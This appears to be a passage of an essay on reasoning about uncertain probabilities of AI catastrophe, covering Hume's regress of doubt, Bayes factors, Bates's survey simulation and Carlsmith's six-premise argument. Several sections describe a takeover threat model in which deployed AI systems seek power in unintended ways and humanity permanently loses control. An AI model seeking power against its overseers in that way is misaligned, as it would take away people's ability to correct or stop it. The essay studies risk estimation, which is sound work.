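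The main reply to Hume is that a doubt can raise an estimate as well as lower it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that a favourable verdict on one's own reliability should strengthen the original belief, even if the verdict is only probable. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, call this gap in Hume's argument the Problem of Direction. A person can know that she might be wrong without knowing whether her confidence was too high or too low. If she then doubts her doubt, she may conclude that she first judged herself too harshly. They also point out that infinitely many reductions need not reduce confidence to zero. Someone who takes off 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5, and keeps halving will never take off more than 20 in total.

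Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, trace the problem to the same missing term that produced the 12%. Many readers of Hume have multiplied the probabilities at each level, which drives the product towards zero. The correct calculation also includes, at each level, the probability of the belief if the judgement above it is false. Their example is a person who has added up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand. Suppose her answer has a 0.9 probability of being right if her favourable judgement of her own reliability is true and 0.5 if it is false, and the same two numbers apply at every higher level. If she has no doubts about her reliability, the probability that her answer is right is 0.9. The first doubt lowers it to 0.86, the second to 0.844, and each further doubt has only 40% of the effect of the one before, so the probability never falls below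 5/6. If the two numbers are instead 0.8 and 0.3, and each judgement about reliability starts out as likely to be false as true, repeated doubt raises the probability towards 0.6.

The expert with the 20% argument is in the same position. If r is 5%, her credence will stay between 5% and 20% however many times she doubts her 60%, because it is always an average of the two. If r is 50%, it will stay between 20% and 50%. Repeated doubt can reduce her credence to zero only if she thinks r is zero.

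The philosopher Keith Lehrer also defended probabilities of probabilities against Hume, in *The Evaluation of Method* (1981). He considers a person who gets different probabilities for the same claim from different methods, such as her own reasoning and the consensus of authorities. She can assign a second probability to each of these, and use the second probabilities as weights to average the first ones. If the weights add up to 1, the average can't be lower than the lowest of the probabilities being averaged.

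Millican's more basic objection is that nobody has to start the regress. A person may have records of how often she solves equations correctly, but she probably has very few of how well she judges her own reliability, and none of how well she judges those judgements. Without such records, reflecting further gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate. This objection seems to merit more attention than the arithmetic, because it separates doubts that should change an estimate from doubts that shouldn't. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects that he had seen the problem by then.

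### When the argument is likelier to fail than the world

Doubt has a predictable direction when an estimate is very close to 0 or 1. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied scientific reports that give tiny probabilities to enormous disasters. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the report's argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

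A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound then adds almost exactly one in a billion to the reader's overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the probability that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%.

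One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report contains a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers, according to which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

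Their main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared it could produce a particle that would turn the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

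The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through billions of years of natural collisions, but nobody could have observed a history in which the Earth was destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this gap when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, below the original bound. So a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) may be very small.

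People who use this reasoning sometimes forget the second factor, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, and objects that such an estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. That must be true of 10⁻⁴⁰. But the chance of a flaw is only an upper limit on the extra risk, which could still be very small after multiplying by the second factor. Ord and colleagues admit that this factor is the hardest to estimate. They show that with a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, it would have to be below 0.15% to keep the expected deaths from the collider under 1,000, and they think it would be overly bold to assume so without a substantive argument. It isn't obvious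 that they are right, since most mistakes in a safety argument presumably don't make disaster any more likely.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise a very low estimate than to lower it, because an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it. Extra uncertainty is more likely to lower an estimate that is close to 100%. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is unsound, and the risk is 50% in that case, the overall risk falls only to about 99.5%. But the chance of survival rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.51%.

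The same reasoning applies to people who put the risk from AI extremely low. If someone has an argument that the risk is one in a million, but admits a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and a 2% risk in that case, their overall estimate should be about 0.1%.

For moderate estimates, Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be tiny, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. They assume that the argument behind the estimate is very unlikely to be flawed. An argument about AI that has a 40% chance of being unsound needs a much larger correction, and whether the estimate should go up or down depends on r, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

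### From 3.38% to 17.42%

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, and he revised the estimate to 3.38% later that month. He first multiplied his probabilities for the stages of an argument for doom and got about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to him, so he applied three corrections that he called Bayes factors. He multiplied by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) thought doom very unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials did not seem alarmed. Together the three corrections reduce 37.5% to 3.38%.

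A Bayes factor is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. It multiplies the odds of the hypothesis, not its probability. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and multiplying by the combined factor of 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. Robins multiplied the probability instead, an error that matters more when the starting probability is higher. Under that method, even someone certain of doom would end up at 9%. Applied to odds, the same factors would take a person from 99% to about 90%.

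In a debate, the podcaster Liron Shapira, who puts his own probability of doom at about 50%, questioned Robins about the factors. Shapira explained in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that humanity's survival so far counts as evidence only if its likelihood depends on whether AI will later kill everyone. But even if AI were going to kill everyone in 2027, people in 2025 would still look back on a history without extinctions. That observation therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change the estimate. Robins conceded that his use of it was "not properly Bayesian reasoning".

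His factor of 0.2 for the superforecasters has a more plausible basis, but it is a strong claim. It means they would be five times as likely to give such low numbers if doom is not coming as if it is. If the danger would stay hidden until late, they might give low numbers either way.

Multiplying several factors also requires each one to account for the earlier evidence. If superforecasters are calm partly because AI developers seem calm, Robins counted some of the same evidence twice. Shapira added that the choice of factors was open-ended, and that with some brainstorming the two could find others that would raise the number again.

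A general suspicion of one's own bias is not evidence for or against a catastrophe, because a person who is prone to alarm will be alarmed whether or not one is coming. But it can be a reason to give less weight to evidence she has already used. Suppose she started at 10%, or odds of 1/9, and then met an argument so persuasive that she gave it a Bayes factor of six, which raised her estimate to 40%. Later she realises that she would probably have been persuaded even if no catastrophe were coming, because all her friends were. If she was only twice as likely to be persuaded if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, her odds should be 2/9, or about 18%. If she was equally likely to be persuaded in both cases, she should return to 10%. This kind of bias gives her no reason to go lower, and she may also have an opposite bias, such as a reluctance to believe that everyone she loves could die.

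Robins came to think that his method had been wrong. In August 2026 he published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. His estimate from the argument alone had risen to 42.22%. He dropped two of the factors and replaced the third with an average, giving a weight of 60% to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Most of the change came from the method. The old factors would have turned 42.22% into 3.8%.

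The two methods are more alike than they look, because multiplying by 0.2 is the same as giving one's own estimate a weight of 20% and an estimate of zero a weight of 80%. The superforecasters whom Robins cited in 2025 had given an average of 0.12%, not zero. By using all three factors, he had in effect put a weight of 91% on there being no risk. Turning 20% into 12% relies on the same assumption.

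The new figure also has weaknesses. The 0.88% estimate is for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which may not match what Robins means by doom. He describes the 60% as largely arbitrary and notes that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9%.

### Corrections with a record behind them

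Millican gives an example that makes the best case for an outside-view correction, meaning one based on how similar judgements have turned out. A man has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if his answer is wrong. His records show that he gets 95% of such equations right, so he should be willing to pay $50 for insurance against a mistake. But suppose he has often assessed his reliability this way, and later feedback has shown that his assessments were always 3 percentage points too high. He should then lower the 95% to 92% and be willing to pay $80, because he knows from his past errors both the direction and the size of the correction.

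Nobody has a record like this for human extinction, though an expert may have one for nearer events. If she gave a 30% probability to each of many alarming developments in AI and only 10% of them happened, she has some reason to lower her estimate of catastrophe too, as long as she reached it in a similar way. A record can also be a reason to raise an estimate. Robins trusts superforecasters less than he used to, partly because they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, but a series of misses in the same direction would justify raising their other estimates about AI.

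Other people's estimates can also help to set r. The expert who is 60% sure of her 20% argument might decide that, if it failed, she would adopt the superforecasters' 0.88%. Her credence would then be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0.88%, or about 12.4%. This is close to the 12% she would have got by multiplying 60% by 20%, but she now has a reason for it that other people can dispute. If she thinks superforecasters underestimate AI and would fall back on 10% instead, her credence is 16%.

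## When the spread around an estimate changes the answer

An expert who thinks the risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 30% should bet on it as if she were sure the risk was 16%, because only the average matters for a bet on a single event. The spread also matters if the danger can recur or if new evidence can arrive before she has to act.

### A danger that returns every year

Suppose someone is certain that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk over the century is about 63%. Someone else thinks the yearly risk is either 0% or 2%, with equal probability. Her average is also 1%, so the two should make the same bets about the coming year. But her risk over the century is either zero or 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%, which averages to about 43%.

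The two differ because extinction can happen only once. Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% raises the century's risk by 24 points, from 63% to 87%, while cutting the yearly risk to zero lowers the century's risk by 63 points. The possibility that the yearly risk is below average therefore lowers the century's risk more than the possibility that it is above average raises it.

If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, the second person's probability that the yearly risk is 2% falls from 50% to 27%, and the risk she expects in the following year falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The first person is certain that the yearly risk is 1%, so she still expects 1%.

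This depends on the unknown rate staying the same. If a new coin toss every January decided whether that year's risk was 0% or 2%, surviving one year would give no information about the next, and the century's risk would be 63% again. AI risk presumably has both fixed and changing parts. Whether a given alignment method works on superintelligence stays much the same from year to year, but the recklessness of governments and companies can change.

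Over short periods, the spread matters only if the risk is high. Over ten years, a certain 1% yearly risk gives a total risk of 9.6%, and an even chance of 0% or 2% a year gives 9.1%. At Paul Christiano's 10% a year, the ten-year risk is 65% if the yearly risk is certain, but 45% if it is equally likely to be 0% or 20%.

### How far new evidence moves an estimate

Suppose every release of a new AI system has the same unknown probability of causing a serious accident, and two people both put this probability at 10%. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a probability with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). It works like a record of past releases, real or imagined, in which a caused accidents and b didn't. The average is a / (a + b), and each new release adds one to a or to b. The first person has a Beta(1, 9) distribution and the second a Beta(10, 90), which has the same average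 but represents ten times as much evidence.

| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an accident at the next release | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation | 9 points | 3 points |
| The same probability after ten safe releases | 5% | 9.1% |
| The same probability if the first release causes an accident | 18.2% | 10.9% |
| Initial probability of at least one accident in ten releases | 53% | 63% |

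Philosophers call the second person's credence more resilient. An observer who heard only "10%" from each would not know that ten safe releases would halve the first person's estimate and barely change the second's.

An estimate can also stay the same because its holder considers the new evidence irrelevant. Someone who thinks today's systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe won't treat their safe release as evidence about stronger ones, so she may keep her 10% estimate after a hundred safe releases even if she is very unsure of it.

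The spread also affects how much further research is worth. Suppose a government can eliminate the risk by pausing AI development, and considers the pause as bad as a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it estimates the risk at 16%, it should pause. But if the 16% is the average of two equally likely values, 2% and 30%, a study that reveals which is right would let it skip the pause in the 2% case. Its expected loss would fall from the equivalent of a 10% chance of catastrophe to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, so the study would be worth as much as removing a 4% chance of catastrophe.

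A government that was sure of the 16% estimate would gain nothing from the study. The same is true if it thought 15% and 17% were equally likely, because it would pause in either case. Research is valuable here only if its results could change the decision and would arrive in time.

### Products of uncertain factors

Many estimates of AI risk come from multiplying several probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI system to acquire a dangerous goal and its developers to miss it, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, which is the product of the two averages (50% × 50%), but their median is 9%.

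For independent factors, spread doesn't change the average of the product, but only pulls the median below that average. Suppose someone sold tickets that pay $100 if this catastrophe happens, and charged $9 each because 9% was the "typical" risk. They would lose $16 per ticket on average.

Correlation does change the average. If both factors are always high together or low together, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. If one is always high when the other is low, the product is always 9%. The average of a product of two factors is the product of their averages plus their covariance, which measures how far they move together. When the two factors here move together, both are 0.4 above their averages or both are 0.4 below, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is the difference between 25% and 41%.

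Such a correlation could arise if the inner workings of AI systems turn out to be very hard to understand, because developers would then find it harder both to give a system good goals and to notice bad ones. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of models that treat humanity's protections as separate layers. He argues that the links between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears.

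The probability of surviving a century is also a product of probabilities, one for each year. If the yearly risk is constant but unknown, the yearly survival probabilities are all high or all low together. That is why the even split between yearly risks of 0% and 2% raised the average probability of survival from 37% to 57%.

### The empty galaxy

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody has seen any sign of aliens when there are so many stars. The usual estimate of how many civilisations the galaxy should contain comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. With plausible-looking numbers, it often predicts hundreds of civilisations or more. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle comes from using a single number for each factor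 when the true values are extremely uncertain.

Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which the probability of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to their average of 0.1 gives a probability of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

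Because the factors in this model are independent, the probability for a single star is one in a billion and the average number of civilisations is 100, with or without the spread. The spread matters because the same unknown factors apply to all 100 billion stars, so if life rarely starts, that is true around every star. The model multiplies uncertain factors and applies the result to many stars, and without that repetition the spread would not affect the probability.

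For a more realistic version, Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published estimates, which ranged from 0.0003 civilisations in the galaxy to 100 million. They picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The results averaged 53 million civilisations, but the median was 100, and 30% of the results were below one. When they used their own assessment of the scientific uncertainty instead, the average was 27 million, the median was 0.32 and 52% of the results were below one. The average can be in the millions even when there is an even chance of being alone, because a few enormous results account for nearly all of that average.

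They then took into account that nobody has detected any aliens. This changed the more uncertain factors more, as with the two people with Beta distributions. The median fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which searches they included. The median lifetime of a civilisation, which was much less uncertain, fell by half at most. The lack of detections is therefore only weak evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, since the rarity of life explains it well enough.

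### "Dissolving" AI risk

Alex Bates (2022) applied this method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest and posted it online under the name Froolow. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, held the contest to find reasons to change its estimates of AI risk. It put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its priorities. The essay later won $25,000 in another contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

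Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where AI risk is a frequent topic, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. All the respondents estimated the probability of each of six stages leading to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. Bates adapted the stages from an argument by Joe Carlsmith. The average answers ranged from 57.0% to 97.2%, and their product was 18.7%. Asked directly for the overall risk, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%. The self-described experts gave higher estimates, with a product of 29.6% and a direct estimate of 39.1%.

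Bates then used the method that Sandberg and colleagues had applied to the Drake equation. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six stages, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%. This is calculated by averaging the log odds and converting the result back to a probability.

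Bates explains that the figure is low because high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% can't raise it. One low answer is enough to make the whole product low, and any of the six stages can produce one. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people worried about AI have systematically overestimated it because they find uncertain probabilities hard to reason about.

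The low draws do occur, and they do lower the median. But Bates did not present 1.6% as negligible, writing that someone whose doctor gave them a 1.6% chance of dying from donating bone marrow to a stranger would have a good deal to think about. Bates's main recommendation is to look at the whole distribution rather than focus on the 1.6%.

### What the 1.6% leaves out

Bates borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, yet there is a 50% chance that the universe is empty, so an average number of civilisations can be misleading about the probability that there are none. An analogous coin for AI would set the probability of extinction itself, say to 3% for tails and 33% for heads. The average of these, 18%, is the overall probability of extinction.

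Ted Sanders, another contestant, made this point in a comment on Schukraft's announcement. He wrote that an expected number of aliens is very different from the probability of finding none, but that it made almost no sense to split a probability into probabilities and take their geometric mean. He softened the criticism after rereading the essay and seeing that Bates was combining the odds implied by different people's answers. But Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same announcement, thought the geometric mean was irrelevant and the headline figure should have been the ordinary average of the simulated products, 9.7%.

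The choice between averaging probabilities and taking the geometric mean of their odds can change whether a bet looks worth taking. Suppose a player wins if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The probability of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the player gains $5 on average, but someone who used the 9% figure would turn the bet down.

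Bates replied to readers that both kinds of average were defensible, but weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds. Many forecasters recommend it for combining the considered opinions of several people. In another comment on Schukraft's announcement, Jaime Sevilla defended it, saying that it has performed best in practice. Sevilla thought Bates's more serious mistake was treating a person's answers at different stages as independent.

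An example with two forecasters shows what Sevilla meant. An optimist gives 10% for each of the six stages, and a pessimist gives 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives an overall risk of one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist. Someone who trusts them equally should be at about 47%. But if a computer picks the answer for each stage at random from one of the two, the average product is only 2.6%. Nearly all the simulated people have a mix of optimistic and pessimistic answers, and a few optimistic answers make the product tiny. The simulation gives the pessimist only a 1 in 64 chance of being right about every stage, instead of 1 in 2.

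The essay itself warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the factors are correlated. In reply to a reader, Bates recalculated the result by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together, which preserves whatever correlation there was:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

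Bates thought the difference between the rows was too small to undermine the argument, because people's estimates of AI risk vary by more than a factor of ten. The columns differ much more. Switching to the ordinary average multiplies the result by six or more, while keeping each person's answers together less than doubles it. At least in this survey, Sevilla seems to have been wrong about which choice mattered more.

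The table also shows that little of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from uncertainty itself. When a computer draws the factors independently, the average product must approach the product of the average answers, as it did with the 25% for two factors, so the simulation should not have changed the average. The 18.7% was higher than 9.7% only because Bates had already combined the answers at each stage using the geometric mean of odds, which gives a higher figure than the ordinary average when most answers are high. The rest of the drop, from 9.7% to 1.6%, came from applying the geometric mean of odds again to the products, most of which are low.

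Geometric means are also sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0% would have brought the result down to zero, so Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. When a reader asked about excluding the highest and lowest tenths of answers, Bates reran the simulation without them, and the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The same respondents' direct estimates, combined in the same way, came to 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying their own answers, so many of them evidently didn't believe the risk that their answers implied.

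### What a "low-risk world" is

The essay's claim about low-risk worlds depends on what a simulated product represents, which several readers found unclear. The claim doesn't depend on using the geometric mean, because about half of the simulated products are below 3% whichever average one prefers.

Bates answered with a story about house fires. An estate agent says that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder explains that an electrician called Smith wired some of them, and that those have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the others have 1%. No house in the area has a 10% risk. The owner of a Smith house should sell it or replace the wiring, the owner of any other house needs no special precautions, and a new owner should first find out who did the wiring.

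The story shows why spread can matter. The figures imply that Smith wired about 18% of the houses, so the risk of at least one fire in five years is about 22%, compared with 41% if every house had a 10% yearly risk. But the spread in the story comes from a fact about each house that the owner can check, while the spread in the survey comes from disagreement between 42 people. A simulated product of 0.5% arises when a computer happens to combine a low answer from one person with answers from five others. No fact about AI corresponds to that 0.5% in the way that Smith's wiring corresponds to the 50% risk.

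One reader sharpened this objection by imagining two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks that something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide humanity's fate. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. They have very different beliefs about the world, but Bates's survey recorded only the single estimate, so a survey full of people like the first would produce the same graph as one full of people like the second.

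The simulation shows that combining these people's answers at random would usually give a low number. This doesn't support the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world. The claim might still be true, but to argue for it, one would have to say which facts make a world low-risk and how likely they are, as Pearl's account of uncertain probabilities requires.

Bates's advice to funders holds up better than the claim itself. The essay recommends separate plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds, and more research into which one we live in. It suggests starting with whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take power, because this stage did the most to separate low-risk worlds from high-risk ones in the simulation. The experts put the probability that such a system would succeed at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for all respondents. Evidence on this question could change people's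 minds, and the answer would affect what a funder should do.

### Which number to quote

Sandberg and colleagues explained the empty galaxy by calculating how likely an empty galaxy would be for each possible set of factors, then averaging those probabilities. Older calculations chose a single value for each factor before working out the probability. The order also matters for AI risk over the century. Averaging the possible yearly risks first gives 63%, but the correct figure is 43%, which comes from calculating the century's risk for each possible yearly risk and then averaging the results.

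An expert estimating the probability of a catastrophe should therefore calculate it for each case she considers possible, then average the results. That average is the figure to use for a bet or for comparing AI with other dangers. If the question is about a catastrophe within a century, she should average the probabilities for the whole century, not the yearly ones.

A median is useful for describing a group's opinions. About half of the existential-risk specialists gave estimates below their median of 4.75% and half gave estimates above it, and a single answer of 100% could hardly have affected it. But medians don't combine like probabilities. In the two-factor example, the median of each factor could reasonably be given as 50%. Multiplying these gives 25%, but the median of the product is 9%. A reader who treats a group's median as its credence may also badly underestimate how worried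 the group is on average.

If the danger can recur, or if people can learn more before they act, an expert should give the separate cases along with the average. For example, an expert whose average is 16% might add, "It's 2% if today's alignment methods work on superintelligence and 30% if they don't, and I think those are equally likely." A listener can then see which research could change the estimate, and by how much.

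## Multiplying the stages of an argument

Bates adapted the survey's argument from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the best-known attempt to estimate AI risk by multiplying probabilities. Carlsmith gave a credence to each of six premises and multiplied the credences to reach his 5% estimate of doom by 2070.

Calculations like this use the chain rule. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating this step for a longer series of claims gives

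P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The claims don't have to be independent, but every factor after the first has to be a conditional probability. The last factor is the probability of the final claim in a world where all the earlier ones have come true, which may be very different from the world the forecaster expects.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The running product is the probability that every premise so far is true.

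| Premise (by 2070, and assuming the earlier ones) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
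| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith doubts the second premise because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without any of them planning strategically. He gives the third only 40%, partly because training might remove most observable power-seeking, and partly because testing and the threat of liability would discourage companies from deploying a system that looked dangerous. He also gives the fifth 40%, because he thinks the world might still recover control after a disaster costing a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

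A reader who now regards the first two premises as settled can multiply Carlsmith's credences for the other four, which gives 9.9%. Those credences are already conditional on the first two premises being true, so she should change them only if she has learned something else that bears on them. Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022, although he didn't change his credences for the individual premises.

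The breakdown also shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises twice the combined probability that Carlsmith did, but gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Most of that gap comes from the fifth premise. Carlsmith notes that the sixth is largely a question of ethics. Without it, his overall estimate is 5.4% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%.

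Twelve other reviewers of the report published estimates, ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, putting the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. Using Carlsmith's 40% for both would have raised his result to 0.7%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, using only three stages, to which he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%.

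### How errors build up

If a conclusion depends on six stages and each has a probability of 90%, the conclusion has a probability of 53%. At 80% per stage it falls to 26%, and at 70% to 12%. Few people could confidently say whether the probability of a claim about the future of AI is 80% or 90%, but over six stages, choosing 90% instead of 80% doubles the result.

The error in the final probability depends on whether the errors at each stage go in the same direction. Suppose the right figure for each of six stages is 84% and a cautious forecaster says 70%. Each of her estimates is too low by a factor of 1.2, so her final answer is 12% instead of 35%, which is too low by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about 3.

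If each answer is equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, most of the errors cancel. On a logarithmic scale the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total error from six answers is typically √6, or about 2.4, times the error from one. The result is then typically wrong by a factor of 1.2^2.4, or about 1.6. A bias that affects all of a forecaster's answers therefore matters more than a mistake in one of them.

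Carlsmith reports that his result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he entered low and high values for every premise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He describes the numbers as unstable and offers them mainly so that others can say which ones they reject.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a probability of 50%, which comes to about 2% overall. By early 2016 Trump had passed the first four. At 50% each, the remaining two stages would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination.

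Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this example to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone breaks an event into stages, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky thought three things usually go wrong.

First, people don't take the conditions seriously enough. To estimate Trump's chances at the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine how he would see Trump after four victories, and Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had kept his earlier opinion. Even people who know the rule tend to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens.

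A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, who has a 45% chance. His chance at the first stage is 49.5%, close to Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six is as high as 6%, because each victory makes it more likely that he is strong. After four victories, the probability that he is strong has risen to 64%, and his chance of winning the last two stages is 59%. A forecaster using this model could reach that 59% without having been wrong about Trump in August, by conditioning on his four victories.

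Yudkowsky's second point is that an event can often happen in more than one way. If some of the stages aren't necessary, their product is the probability of one route to the event, which can be much smaller than the probability of the event. He didn't think this had done much harm in Silver's case.

The third problem is that people prefer probabilities near the middle. If six stages each deserve 95%, the right answer is 74%, but someone who gives each stage 80% because higher numbers feel uncomfortable will get 26%. Adding stages can then make almost anything look unlikely, which gives anyone who wants a low number a motive to add them. Warnings about overconfidence make this worse. The market's 74% implied something like 90% for Trump's fifth stage and 80% for his sixth, which Yudkowsky said would have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the market.

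### Defences of multiplication

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities can't give a wrong answer. One person who replied to Yudkowsky complained that the name of the fallacy makes this unclear, because it could refer to the mistakes people make when estimating in stages or to the practice itself. A critic who calls an estimate an example of the fallacy still has to say which stage is wrong.

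Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were all conditional and that he had considered only one route because it was far more likely than the others. He also denied being biased, saying he would love cryonics to work and had been mostly persuaded until he tried the calculation. Another reader defended part of the criticism, arguing that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that would also make the later stages more likely to succeed. Adjusting some thirty probabilities for every such reason is very hard.

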